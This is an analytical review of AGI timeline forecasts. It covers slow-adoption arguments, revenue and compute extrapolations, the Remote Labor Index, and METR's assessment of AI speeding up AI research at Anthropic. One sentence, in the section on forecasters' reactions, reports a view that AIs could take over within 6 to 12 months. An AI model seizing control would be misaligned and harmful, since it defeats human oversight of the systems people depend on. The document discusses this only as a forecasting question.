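Most of these researchers are vaguer about dates than their place in the debate suggests. Marcus's "number one prediction" in Dubai was that AGI will not arrive in 2027. He therefore disagrees with Lifland and colleagues, who think an even stronger kind of AI may well arrive before 2028, but his prediction is compatible with AGI in 2029. LeCun said in 2024 that human-level AI would take years, if not a decade, which is later than many company leaders expect but earlier than the median in most surveys of researchers. Lightcone (2026), a podcast that interviewed Chollet in March under headings that included "AGI by 2030?", summarises his view as being that general intelligence may need a fundamentally different approach, which could take two years or fifty to develop.

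Brooks is the exception because he published dated predictions in January 2018, which he has reviewed every year since. He predicted that a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog would arrive no earlier than 2048. Hiltzik (2026), in *A leading technologist deflates hype over robots*, quotes him as saying that this is "so much harder than most people imagine". He labels a robot that understands people as a six-year-old does "not in my lifetime", by which he means not before 2050. He also expects several promising alternatives to today's simplified artificial neurons by 2036, but no clear winner among them.

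Brooks's record deserves some weight. He judges that his predictions have held up well and were, if anything, slightly too optimistic, and he correctly expected the next big thing in AI no earlier than 2023. But he is grading himself, many of the predictions concern cars and rockets, and he did not foresee that the next big thing would be language models. He retired the old prediction tables in mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, partly because many things had gone in directions nobody expected. He may be better at judging how slowly engineering products spread than how soon a new idea will appear.

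The ARC-AGI tests give a rough idea of how long a missing ingredient can take to find. Chollet published the first test in 2019, and larger models made little progress on it for five years. He was right that scale alone would not be enough. The advance came in 2024, when OpenAI's o1 and o3 models learned to reason at length before answering. On the second test, GPT-4.5 scored 0% in 2025, while the competition's winning score was 24% that year and 91% in 2026. So at least one ingredient was missing, but finding and applying it took years rather than decades.

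That record may overstate AI's abilities, because researchers can test an idea within a day when a puzzle is scored quickly and automatically. The abilities that still look weakest are dexterity, learning over months and reliable judgement in open-ended work, all of which are slow to test and hard to score. Robot hands wear out, for example, and measuring what a system learns over six months takes six months. This difficulty is a better reason to expect a long wait than any claim that language models can only repeat their training data. The argument would weaken if skills that robots learned in simulation worked unchanged in ordinary homes, or if short tests turned out to predict performance over months.

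Funding also affects how soon AGI could arrive. Marcus argues that venture capital has narrowed AI research to language models over the past five years, and that a market crash could help in the long run by encouraging other approaches. If he is right, the alternatives have progressed slowly partly because few people have worked on them, and well-funded attempts such as AMI Labs might develop the missing abilities sooner than past progress suggests. But a crash would also leave less money for every approach, including the ones he prefers.

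## The case for decades: slow adoption and scarce resources

Even an AI system with none of these gaps would not do the world's work immediately. Someone would have to turn it into products, employers would have to reorganise around those products, and someone would have to pay for the chips and electricity. Some researchers expect these steps to take decades, however capable the AI is.

### From a method to ordinary use

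Two Princeton computer scientists, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, present the best-known version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades to do it. Narayanan's World Bank conference slides of the same title divide the path into four stages.

| Stage | Example | What slows it | How to measure it |
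|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models | Researchers crowd around the same ideas | Benchmarks |
| Products | A code editor with AI built in | Making a capable system reliable | Trials with professionals |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Learning to use it; safety | Surveys |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each user | Changes to organisations, laws and norms | Economic statistics |

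Test scores measure only the first stage. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but much of lawyers' most important work, such as preparing a filing, is hard to benchmark because it has no single right answer.

The later stages can also hold back the earlier ones, because AI often has to learn from use. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games, improved by playing against itself for a few hours. Driverless cars improve in a similar loop, as better cars can drive in more conditions and collect better data. That loop took more than two decades because each expansion had to be safe before it could go ahead. The problem is milder in offices, but much of what an organisation knows is not written down and many firms won't share their data, so an AI may have to learn the same kind of job separately at each firm.

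Regulation also delays adoption. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, coding assistants spread widely among software developers within one to four years of release. Medical systems that match people at diagnosis in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and physician training. Some institutions take decades to change. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a September 2025 follow-up by Kapoor and Narayanan, notes that air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. Cheaper work also doesn't always make services cheaper. In a podcast (Rozenshtein, Curl and colleagues, 2026), Narayanan and the law student Justin Curl argue that the structure of the legal profession will keep AI from cutting costs dramatically any time soon.

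This argument does not imply that AGI itself is far off. Kapoor and Narayanan expect slow effects even if AI's abilities keep improving rapidly, and they write that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view. By the same reasoning, a lack of breakthroughs should not count in its favour. News from the laboratories is therefore a poor test of the view, and the evidence has to come from workplaces. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

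### What happened when coding became cheap

Software is a good test of the limits on adoption because AI is furthest along there and few regulations restrict its use. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, describe the work as a sandwich, with writing code as the middle layer between people deciding what to build and people testing the result and answering for it. They cite a study of 100,000 GitHub developers in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases.

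Suppose writing code is a share p of the work behind a release, and agents do that part eight times as fast. Output then grows by a factor of

1/(1 − p + p/8).

For this to equal 1.3, p must be about 26%. That is plausible, since earlier studies found that developers spend between 9% and 61% of their time coding. Even if coding became instant, releases would rise by only 36%. Lines of code are a crude measure of speed, but the calculation shows how a huge improvement in one part of a job can have a small effect on the whole.

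Narayanan and Kapoor think that better AI will not remove the other two layers, partly because people can choose to stay accountable for what they ship. But much of the last layer is testing, which would speed up if AI were as good at checking code as at writing it. If agents did three-quarters of all the work at eight times the speed, releases would nearly triple. The 30% figure was measured with agents that still needed a lot of checking. In another data set that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, only 44% of the code that agents produced ended up in what users saved to their projects.

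### The example of electricity

Steam power is a good precedent for slow adoption. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that it raised British productivity noticeably only after 1830, more than half a century after James Watt's engine (cited in IMF 2025). At first, steam-powered industries were too small a part of the economy to affect overall productivity much. Firms also had to move their workers into factories.

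Electricity followed a similar course in the United States. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 only 3% of homes had electric lighting, according to *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a summary of research by the economic historian Paul David. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine drove the machines through shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand wherever the shafts ran. Many early electric factories replaced the engine with a motor and kept much of the rest. The large gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the machines in the order of the work and build lighter, single-storey factories. This design became dominant in the 1920s, and productivity growth in manufacturing rose by about five percentage points in the decade after 1919.

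If AI took about four decades to produce large gains, as electric power did, those gains would arrive in the early 2060s, counting from ChatGPT's release in late 2022. But there are good reasons to expect software to spread faster. Anthropic (2025) points out that AI runs on digital equipment people already have, and that they can use it by typing or speaking, without special training. To adopt electric power, factory owners had to build new plants or wait for old ones to wear out.

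AGI might not require much reorganisation. A company that hires a remote worker does not redesign itself around her. She learns its software and joins its meetings, and an AI that could do any remote job could presumably do the same. Kapoor and Narayanan could answer that a new employee spends months picking up what nobody has written down, which AI still does badly. That is a good answer for now, but it would no longer hold if AI could learn on the job. Accountability would remain a barrier, though mostly for work where mistakes have serious consequences.

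### Users and hours

AI use has grown very fast. In the United States, 40% of employees used it at work in 2025, up from 20% in 2023, and Anthropic estimates that AI took two years to reach adoption rates that took the internet about five. By 2026, 60% of American adults used language models, according to a Pew Research Center figure in Forward Future's *Why don't people care about AI agents yet*. Agents have spread more slowly, according to the same newsletter, because users must connect their accounts, grant permissions and supervise the results.

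The number of users is a poor measure of how much work AI does. ChatGPT's early growth also soon slowed, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* notes that it apparently took about a year to go from 100 million users to 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose one on any given day. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began switching to such a model automatically. The episode supports both sides, because most people ignored a much better tool for a year, but one product change then removed the obstacle almost overnight.

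Narayanan estimates that when 40% of American adults used generative AI, it was involved in only 0.5–3.5% of work hours and raised labour productivity by 0.125–0.875%. Each hour of use therefore saved about a quarter of an hour. At that rate, people would have to use AI for 40% of all work hours to raise productivity by 10%. The estimate predates the agents of 2026, which can work for hours without a person, so both the hours of use and the savings are probably higher now. But even *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, concedes that Kapoor and Narayanan are "probably closer to right than wrong" in doubting that the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035.

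### Extrapolating from revenue

*The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gives a median forecast of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work. Ege Erdil, then at the research group Epoch AI, based the forecast on AI revenue, which should rise as AI does more of the world's work.

Erdil first estimates what that work is worth. Wages make up about 60% of American output, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, which comes to $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so multiplying by four gives roughly $30 trillion. Other countries have fewer such jobs, so he lowers the figure to $20 trillion.

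He then asks when the revenue of NVIDIA, the main maker of AI chips, would reach that level. In the quarter that ended in January 2025, NVIDIA reported $39.3 billion, equivalent to $157 billion a year. Reaching $20 trillion from there takes seven doublings. If revenue keeps growing by the same percentage each year, Erdil finds that it would get there in 7–8 years. But since early 2023, NVIDIA had been adding a fairly steady $20 billion of annualised revenue each quarter. At that rate, $80 billion a year, adding the remaining $19.8 trillion would take about 248 years.

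Erdil thinks the straight line is much too pessimistic and prefers a curve in between, where the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes 1/0.7 = 1.4 years, the seventh takes 8.5 years, and all seven together take 26 years.

The straight line put annualised revenue a year later at about $237 billion, and the geometric curve put it at about $300 billion. NVIDIA reported $68.1 billion for the quarter to January 2026, or $272 billion a year, about halfway between the two. Its annual growth had slowed only slightly, from 78% to 73%.

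NVIDIA's revenue measures what companies spend on AI hardware, which could far exceed what AI earns. The revenue of AI companies is a better guide to the work customers pay for. In April 2025, Erdil put the whole industry's revenue in the "low tens of billions" of dollars. Todd reported that by July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had passed $100 billion a year. If the starting figure was $30 billion, revenue doubled about every nine months. The next table repeats Erdil's calculation with the newer figures.

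| How revenue grows | NVIDIA, from January 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic, from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| By the same percentage each year | 8 years | 5–6 years |
| Growth rate falls 30% per doubling | 24 years | 24 years |
| By the same number of dollars each year | 171 years | About 350 years |

The AI companies' revenue has grown far too fast to fit a straight line, yet the date in the middle row is still around 2050 in both columns. Almost all of the difference between 2032 and 2050 comes from the assumed slowdown, and the data so far cover too short a period to confirm or refute it.

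The $20 trillion threshold matters just as much. Kapoor and Narayanan observe that once people automate something, its price tends to drop steeply. If AI did all remote work for a tenth of current wages, revenue would need to reach only $2 trillion, which it would do in about five or six years even on the slowing curve. Erdil's long forecast therefore depends on AI being roughly as expensive as people when it first takes over their work.

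Erdil argues that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but in 2025 were only about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at research tasks that involve many steps. He expects the advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on work that evolution prepared people to do well. He also calculated that AI earned only about $10,000 a year for each H100, a standard NVIDIA chip, which is close to world output per person. The earnings per chip may have changed since then. At that rate, two companies would need ten million such chips to earn $100 billion between them, but the whole world had only a few million in early 2025.

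Erdil expects growth in the wider economy to speed up only some time after AI can do all remote work. His median estimate for when American growth will exceed 5% a year is 2055–2060, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*.

### Chips, electricity and money

Whether AI is cheap depends partly on how much computing it needs. Erdil assumes that a brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that AI will at first need at least as much computing as the people it replaces. Eight billion brains would perform 8 × 10²⁴ operations a second. At the end of 2024, all of NVIDIA's data-centre chips could perform about 4 × 10²¹, the equivalent of four million brains. Matching eight billion brains would take 11 doublings of that capacity. Erdil calculates that after 20 more years of falling chip prices, $10 trillion a year would buy 10²⁶ operations a second, which is more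 than enough to match them.

But automating remote work would take far less computing power than matching every brain on Earth. If one person in ten has a remote job, and chips work all 168 hours of the week instead of 40, the requirement falls by a factor of 42. Fewer than six doublings would then be enough. The figure for the brain is very uncertain, so the requirement could be much higher or lower.

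The two targets would require very different amounts of electricity. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and draws up to 700 watts, while a brain runs on about 20 watts. At the H100's efficiency, Erdil's 10²⁶ operations a second would need 70 terawatts, about 20 times the world's average electricity output, so chips would have to become far more efficient first. If their efficiency doubled every three years, the requirement after 20 years would be 0.7 terawatts, a fifth of present output. The smaller target would need only about 0.13 terawatts even with H100s, or 4% of present output. Supplying that would still mean building power stations and transmission lines on a huge scale, but it would not have to take decades.

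Memory chips are already scarce. Supply agreements and committed AI orders take up about half of available memory capacity, according to estimates by the market researcher IDC reported in Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). IDC expects smartphone shipments to fall by about 14% in 2026 as prices rise. AI companies have thus been growing partly by outbidding the makers of phones and computers. This cannot continue for long, because going from half of the world's memory to all of it would be only one doubling. After that, growth would depend on new factories, which take years to build, and on designs that need less memory.

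Investors have become less willing to assume that the growth will continue. Chip shares lost a quarter of their value in October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026) reports worries about how companies will finance their AI spending and whether it will pay off. Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money for data centres, especially for companies that are not yet profitable.

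Erdil cites the dotcom boom as a precedent for a sudden slowdown. The revenue of internet companies doubled every year on average in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion. After the crash, growth was about ten times slower, and revenue has doubled at most twice since 2000 after adjusting for inflation. The companies had become too large a part of the economy to keep doubling every year, even though people kept using the internet. AI spending would meet a similar limit, since $10 trillion a year is about 8% of present world output.

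Two bad months for shares are weak evidence that this limit is near, particularly when revenue has grown faster than forecasters expected. Investment can probably keep rising for a few more years, because large technology companies can pay for much of it from their profits. Seven more doublings at the recent pace are much less likely, unless AI first makes the whole economy grow faster.

### The Remote Labor Index

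Erdil relied on revenue partly because, in April 2025, no benchmark measured whether AI could do remote work. Six months later, Mazeika and colleagues introduced one in the *Remote Labor Index* (2025). They collected 240 freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to complete, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the professional did, and human judges compare the two results. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

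In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The odds of success rose from 1:39 to about 7:10, a 27-fold increase in 13 months. At that rate, the score would reach 95% by the end of 2027. This extrapolation is risky because the remaining projects may be harder and the next-best models in Anthropic's comparison scored only about 21%. But progress this fast is hard to reconcile with a 20-year median for AI's *ability* to do remote work, and it is strong evidence against the view that benchmark scores would not carry over to paid work.

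The Index is weaker evidence against Kapoor and Narayanan. Each project comes with a brief that someone has already written, so the Index mostly tests the work between writing the brief and checking the result. If an agent succeeds on 41% of projects, a client still needs someone who can tell which ones failed. The Index has nevertheless made the disagreement easier to settle. If agents come to match professionals on nearly all such projects, and clients still pay people to do most of them five years later, adoption will have proved to be the real barrier. If clients instead switch to agents within a year or two, the slow spread of electricity will have been a poor guide to the spread of AI.

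## The case for a few years: AI that speeds up AI research

Most arguments for a long wait assume that people will do the remaining research at roughly the same pace as before. If AI does much of it instead, work that would have taken people 20 years could take far less. This is the main argument for early dates, and it was mostly theoretical until November 2026, when outside researchers published measurements from inside an AI company.

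### The feedback loop

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows why it might not. Its model starts with algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when engineers learn to train an equally capable system with half the computing power. Higher efficiency makes AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find the next improvement. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work.

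The loop sustains itself if

a + b × c > 1.

Here a is the percentage by which the yearly improvement in efficiency grows when efficiency rises by 1% and AI gives no extra help. A 1% rise in efficiency also makes AI c% more capable, and each 1% gain in capability raises the yearly improvement by b%. If a is 0.5 and b × c is 0.3, then a + b × c is 0.8, and progress slows down unless the company keeps adding researchers or chips. If b × c is 0.6 instead, the sum is 1.1, and progress speeds up with the same people and chips. So even full automation of AI research would not guarantee an explosion, because b × c could still be too small.

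Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop's present strength with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. In recent years efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled annually, so each doubling of efficiency took a doubling of effort. For AI to supply that effort, a 4.5-point gain must double research productivity, which means raising it by roughly 15% per point. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest that the actual increase has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, 4.5 points raise productivity by only about half, so the acceleration dies out.

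This result could easily be wrong. The calculation assumes that algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, but estimates range from threefold to tenfold. With tenfold growth and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the loop already sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues also note that the gain per point has been rising.

A loop that sustains itself for a while can still run into a bottleneck. Suppose training consists of two equally expensive processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that process free, the total cost only halves, so progress would speed up for a while and then slow down instead of continuing to accelerate.

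Computing power for experiments is the bottleneck that economists have studied most. Researchers have to test their ideas, and a million automated ones may end up waiting for the same chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked at how four AI companies divided their spending between staff and computing from 2014 to 2024. They estimated how easily staff and computing can replace each other, on a scale where values above 1 favour an intelligence explosion and values below 1 make it implausible. Using total research computing, they got 2.58. Using the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models, they got −0.10, which is effectively zero. They had only 27 data points and had to assume that research computing was always a third of training computing, so the study leaves the question open.

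### From coding to research to everything else

The AI Futures Project divides the route to very capable AI into steps. At the "automated coder" step, AI writes all of a company's software, but people still choose which experiments to run. A superhuman AI researcher also needs what Lifland and colleagues call "research taste", the ability to pick promising experiments and learn from the results. Taste matters a lot when computing power is scarce, because a researcher with better judgement needs fewer experiments. Automated researchers would then work on AI's remaining weaknesses until AI outperformed the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

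METR's time-horizon measurements mostly track the coding step. METR originally found that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew by a factor of 3.3 a year. *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time at about 3.5 months for models released since 2024, or a factor of roughly 11 a year. But the tasks are checked automatically, and code for real projects has to do more than pass automatic checks. According to a March 2026 finding in METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that pass the tests on a popular benchmark.

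Faster progress doesn't by itself show that AI is speeding up research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability and tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, a new kind of system that people had invented. Measuring how much of the acceleration came from AI's own work required evidence from inside an AI company.

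### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They studied Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let the team use its models for free.

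The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

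METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for *training* had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors had probably helped to start it in late 2025. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

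Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Even people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. The public can see the benchmark trend but not the main reasons for the 80% estimate, so the estimate deserves much less confidence than the trend.

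Anthropic's public statements about its progress were more cautious than its private ones, even though it was preparing to sell shares to the public and so had a reason to appear to be progressing quickly. In August it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR said publicly that Anthropic's published account had understated the acceleration, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). In a separate review, METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research (METR, 2026).

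A more serious limitation is that the figures cover well-specified tasks, which a computer or another AI can grade. Progress on messier work may have sped up less or not at all.

### How a doubling leads to forecasts for 2027

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that AI has to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two to double overall progress. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power for training. If algorithms normally contribute between half and two-thirds of progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

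Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery is proportional to

√(labour × computing for experiments).

If experiments stay on their old trend, discovering algorithms three times as fast therefore takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range becomes 4 to 9 times. Because researchers have used up some of the easier ideas, she raises it to about 10, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day.

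Anthropic's staff reported a similar speed-up, of about 12 times, in informal emoji polls. But people are bad at judging such speed-ups. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and its framing.

Lifland and colleagues translate METR's estimate into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI alone, or about 80% of a doubling (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a figure that high by November 2026. The 1.7 figure put Anthropic five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

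| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit of each point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, assuming that software improvements alone can sustain the loop | Some time in 2027 |
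| The AI Futures model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The model that includes the feedback loop gives the earliest date. That date is later if the model's runs must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026, because they then start from slower growth. The group's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is based on these results. The 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 also depends on the last step being quick.

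The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them rely on data from one company or on its employees' impressions. Small changes in such models also shift the predicted date considerably. METR's *Notes* include a simplified version of the AI Futures model, published in February 2026, that put 99% automation of AI research around 2032. New data explain part of the difference, but a forecast that can shift by about five years in nine months could also shift back.

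Other prominent forecasters also changed their minds after METR's report. Mowshowitz reports that the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano now expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. Patel now forecasts superintelligence by 2030, which is much less extreme. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. These people are largely reacting to the same report, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

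The report surprised specialists who had followed the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an explainer but soon had doubts. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR ruled out computing power for training as the cause, but not computing power for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips, because otherwise they will spend their time waiting for results.

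This changes Cotra's calculation considerably. If algorithms are improving 2.5 times as fast and only labour has changed, researchers must be working 6.25 times as fast. If labour and experiments have both grown 2.5 times faster than before, the same improvement needs a speed-up of only 2.5 times. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once the extra computing is counted.

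The difference between gains from AI and gains from extra chips matters for forecasts, even if AI was the reason for buying the chips and may fairly be credited with the past gains. A company can copy software at almost no cost, but extra chips have to come from suppliers or from its other work. An acceleration that depends on chips will slow down when they run short, even if AI keeps getting better at research.

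Tadepalli also doubts that researchers are working anything like ten times as fast. His calculation uses a formula of Greenblatt's, in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × computing^0.45.

By this formula, a sevenfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic should prefer losing 91% of its experimental computing to losing its best AI. Tadepalli suspects that few Anthropic researchers would accept that trade.

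OpenAI asked its own researchers about such a trade. The median answer was to give up 30% of their team's computing, or 40% of its headcount, to use the best available AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Losing 30% of the computing slows progress to 0.7^0.45, or 85%, of its former pace. To make up for that, labour must be about 1.3 times as productive, and the headcount answer leads to a similar figure. A speed-up of 1.3 raises overall progress by only 10–12%, far from a doubling.

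This is a better question than asking people how many times faster they feel, because it makes them consider what they would lose. The answers are still opinions, and they leave out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. OpenAI may also have benefited less from AI than Anthropic. Tadepalli himself thinks the true speed-up was slightly higher than the survey implies. If he is right, either experiments explain much of Anthropic's acceleration or the benchmark figures overstate it.

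Google DeepMind's progress also supports Tadepalli's view. Its newest Gemini models have caught up on many public benchmarks, even though its published results on automating research look more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. If better internal AI gave its owner a decisive lead in research, a company that fell behind should find it hard to recover. Tadepalli concedes that DeepMind may still be behind on models it has not released.

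### Whether the gains compound

Even a real doubling caused entirely by AI could be a one-off gain. Before METR's report, the futurist Ramez Naam argued that the loop is too weak to sustain itself. He estimates in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026) that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to do so. He thinks progress keeps getting harder, so companies need exponentially more resources, and perhaps better AI too, to keep up the present pace.

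Cunningham and colleagues find a much smaller gap, since a loop only about 1.7 times as strong would go from 9% to 15% per point. The two estimates differ too much for either to support a confident forecast, but both put the loop below the threshold. METR's findings weaken another of Naam's arguments, that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that the recent trend in released models could still be a single jump, but that Anthropic's unreleased models make a continuing acceleration more likely. Still, a year of faster progress is too short to tell whether the pace will keep rising.

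Naam's objection is also weaker support for long timelines than it may seem. He expects AI to advance very fast compared with almost any other technology, but without a sudden explosion. Even if the loop never sustains itself, companies can still make progress by adding chips and people, and AGI could arrive in the 2030s.

Direct tests of AI's research skills have given mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues review AI companies' own reports, which show that recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but usually fail at complex debugging. They also cite Si and colleagues (2025), who found that AI's research ideas earned high ratings compared with people's, and Trehan and Chopra (2026), who found weaknesses in AI's research taste and execution.

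Benchmark problems differ from those of training a real model, but these results fit METR's observation that AI working alone cannot yet make the most important contributions to training. An AI can save researchers a lot of time on code and analysis even if it can't run a whole project.

### Work outside AI research

The two sides disagree most about what would happen after AI research became automated. Lifland and colleagues treat the step from a superhuman AI researcher to top-expert-dominating AI as further AI research, which the AI would by then be doing itself. Tadepalli replies that METR measured progress towards automating AI research and provided no evidence about that last step. People with long timelines often accept that AI research will speed up but expect other fields to need data that research on algorithms can't supply.

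Cunningham and colleagues build this possibility into their model by separating "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which produce most economic value. Only the narrow ones speed up further AI research. AI could therefore keep getting better at optimising code and training methods while its ability to manage a company or treat patients improved much more slowly. The researchers consider it plausible that the acceleration would be limited to tasks with easily checked answers, including much of mathematics and programming.

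AI research suits automation because a small experiment can show within hours whether an idea works. Much other work gives slow feedback, as in drug trials, or relies on knowledge that nobody has written down. Some cognitive work also depends on physical steps, as when a chemist must run one experiment before choosing the next.

But people learn these jobs without millions of examples. If automated researchers found a way for AI to learn from as little experience as people need, scarce data would no longer be much of an obstacle. They might also build simulations good enough to replace many slow experiments. Nobody knows how hard these inventions would be. The acceleration at Anthropic is weak evidence either way, because METR measured it on tasks that are easy to grade.

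### What would settle it in 2027

It would be useful to know how fast AI improves when a company's computing for experiments grows no faster than it used to. If Anthropic's models still improved at twice the old rate, Tadepalli's main explanation would be wrong. If the pace fell back toward the old rate, METR's 80% would look much too high. The necessary figures may become public. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes tracking how much of its AI research is done by AI and how it allocates its computing.

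OpenAI could also repeat its survey. If the median answer stays near 40% of headcount throughout 2027, no superhuman AI researcher is close, since a company that had one would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI. If the median rises above 90% and managers start to act accordingly, Lifland and colleagues will have been roughly right about this step.

Cunningham and colleagues think tests on real training problems would be especially informative. An AI that regularly invented training methods as good as the best human ones, without people choosing its experiments, would have much of the research taste that a superhuman AI researcher needs.

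Task lengths could help as well. From the 12-hour horizon of February 2026, doubling every seven months would give about 106 hours by the end of 2027, and doubling every 3.5 months would give about 940. Those results are far enough apart to show which trend has held, provided METR can find enough tasks that take people several months.

None of these observations would show that the gains carry over to other work. Evidence for that would be unusually fast improvement at things AI developers cannot grade automatically, such as holding a job for six months, running a small business at a profit or working in an unfamiliar laboratory. If automated research arrived in 2027 and these abilities followed within a year, the best remaining argument for long timelines would fail. If research became automated but these abilities still improved only at their old pace, top-expert-dominating AI could remain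 many years away even though the loop had worked. A deliberate slowdown would leave the question open, because the forecasts for 2027 assume there won't be one.

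## When people and AI do better together, and when people make the result worse

People already share a great deal of work with AI, and someone has to decide who does what. In *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence*, Korteling, van de Boer-Visschedijk and colleagues (2021) argue from the differences between brains and computers that people and AI should each do what they do best.

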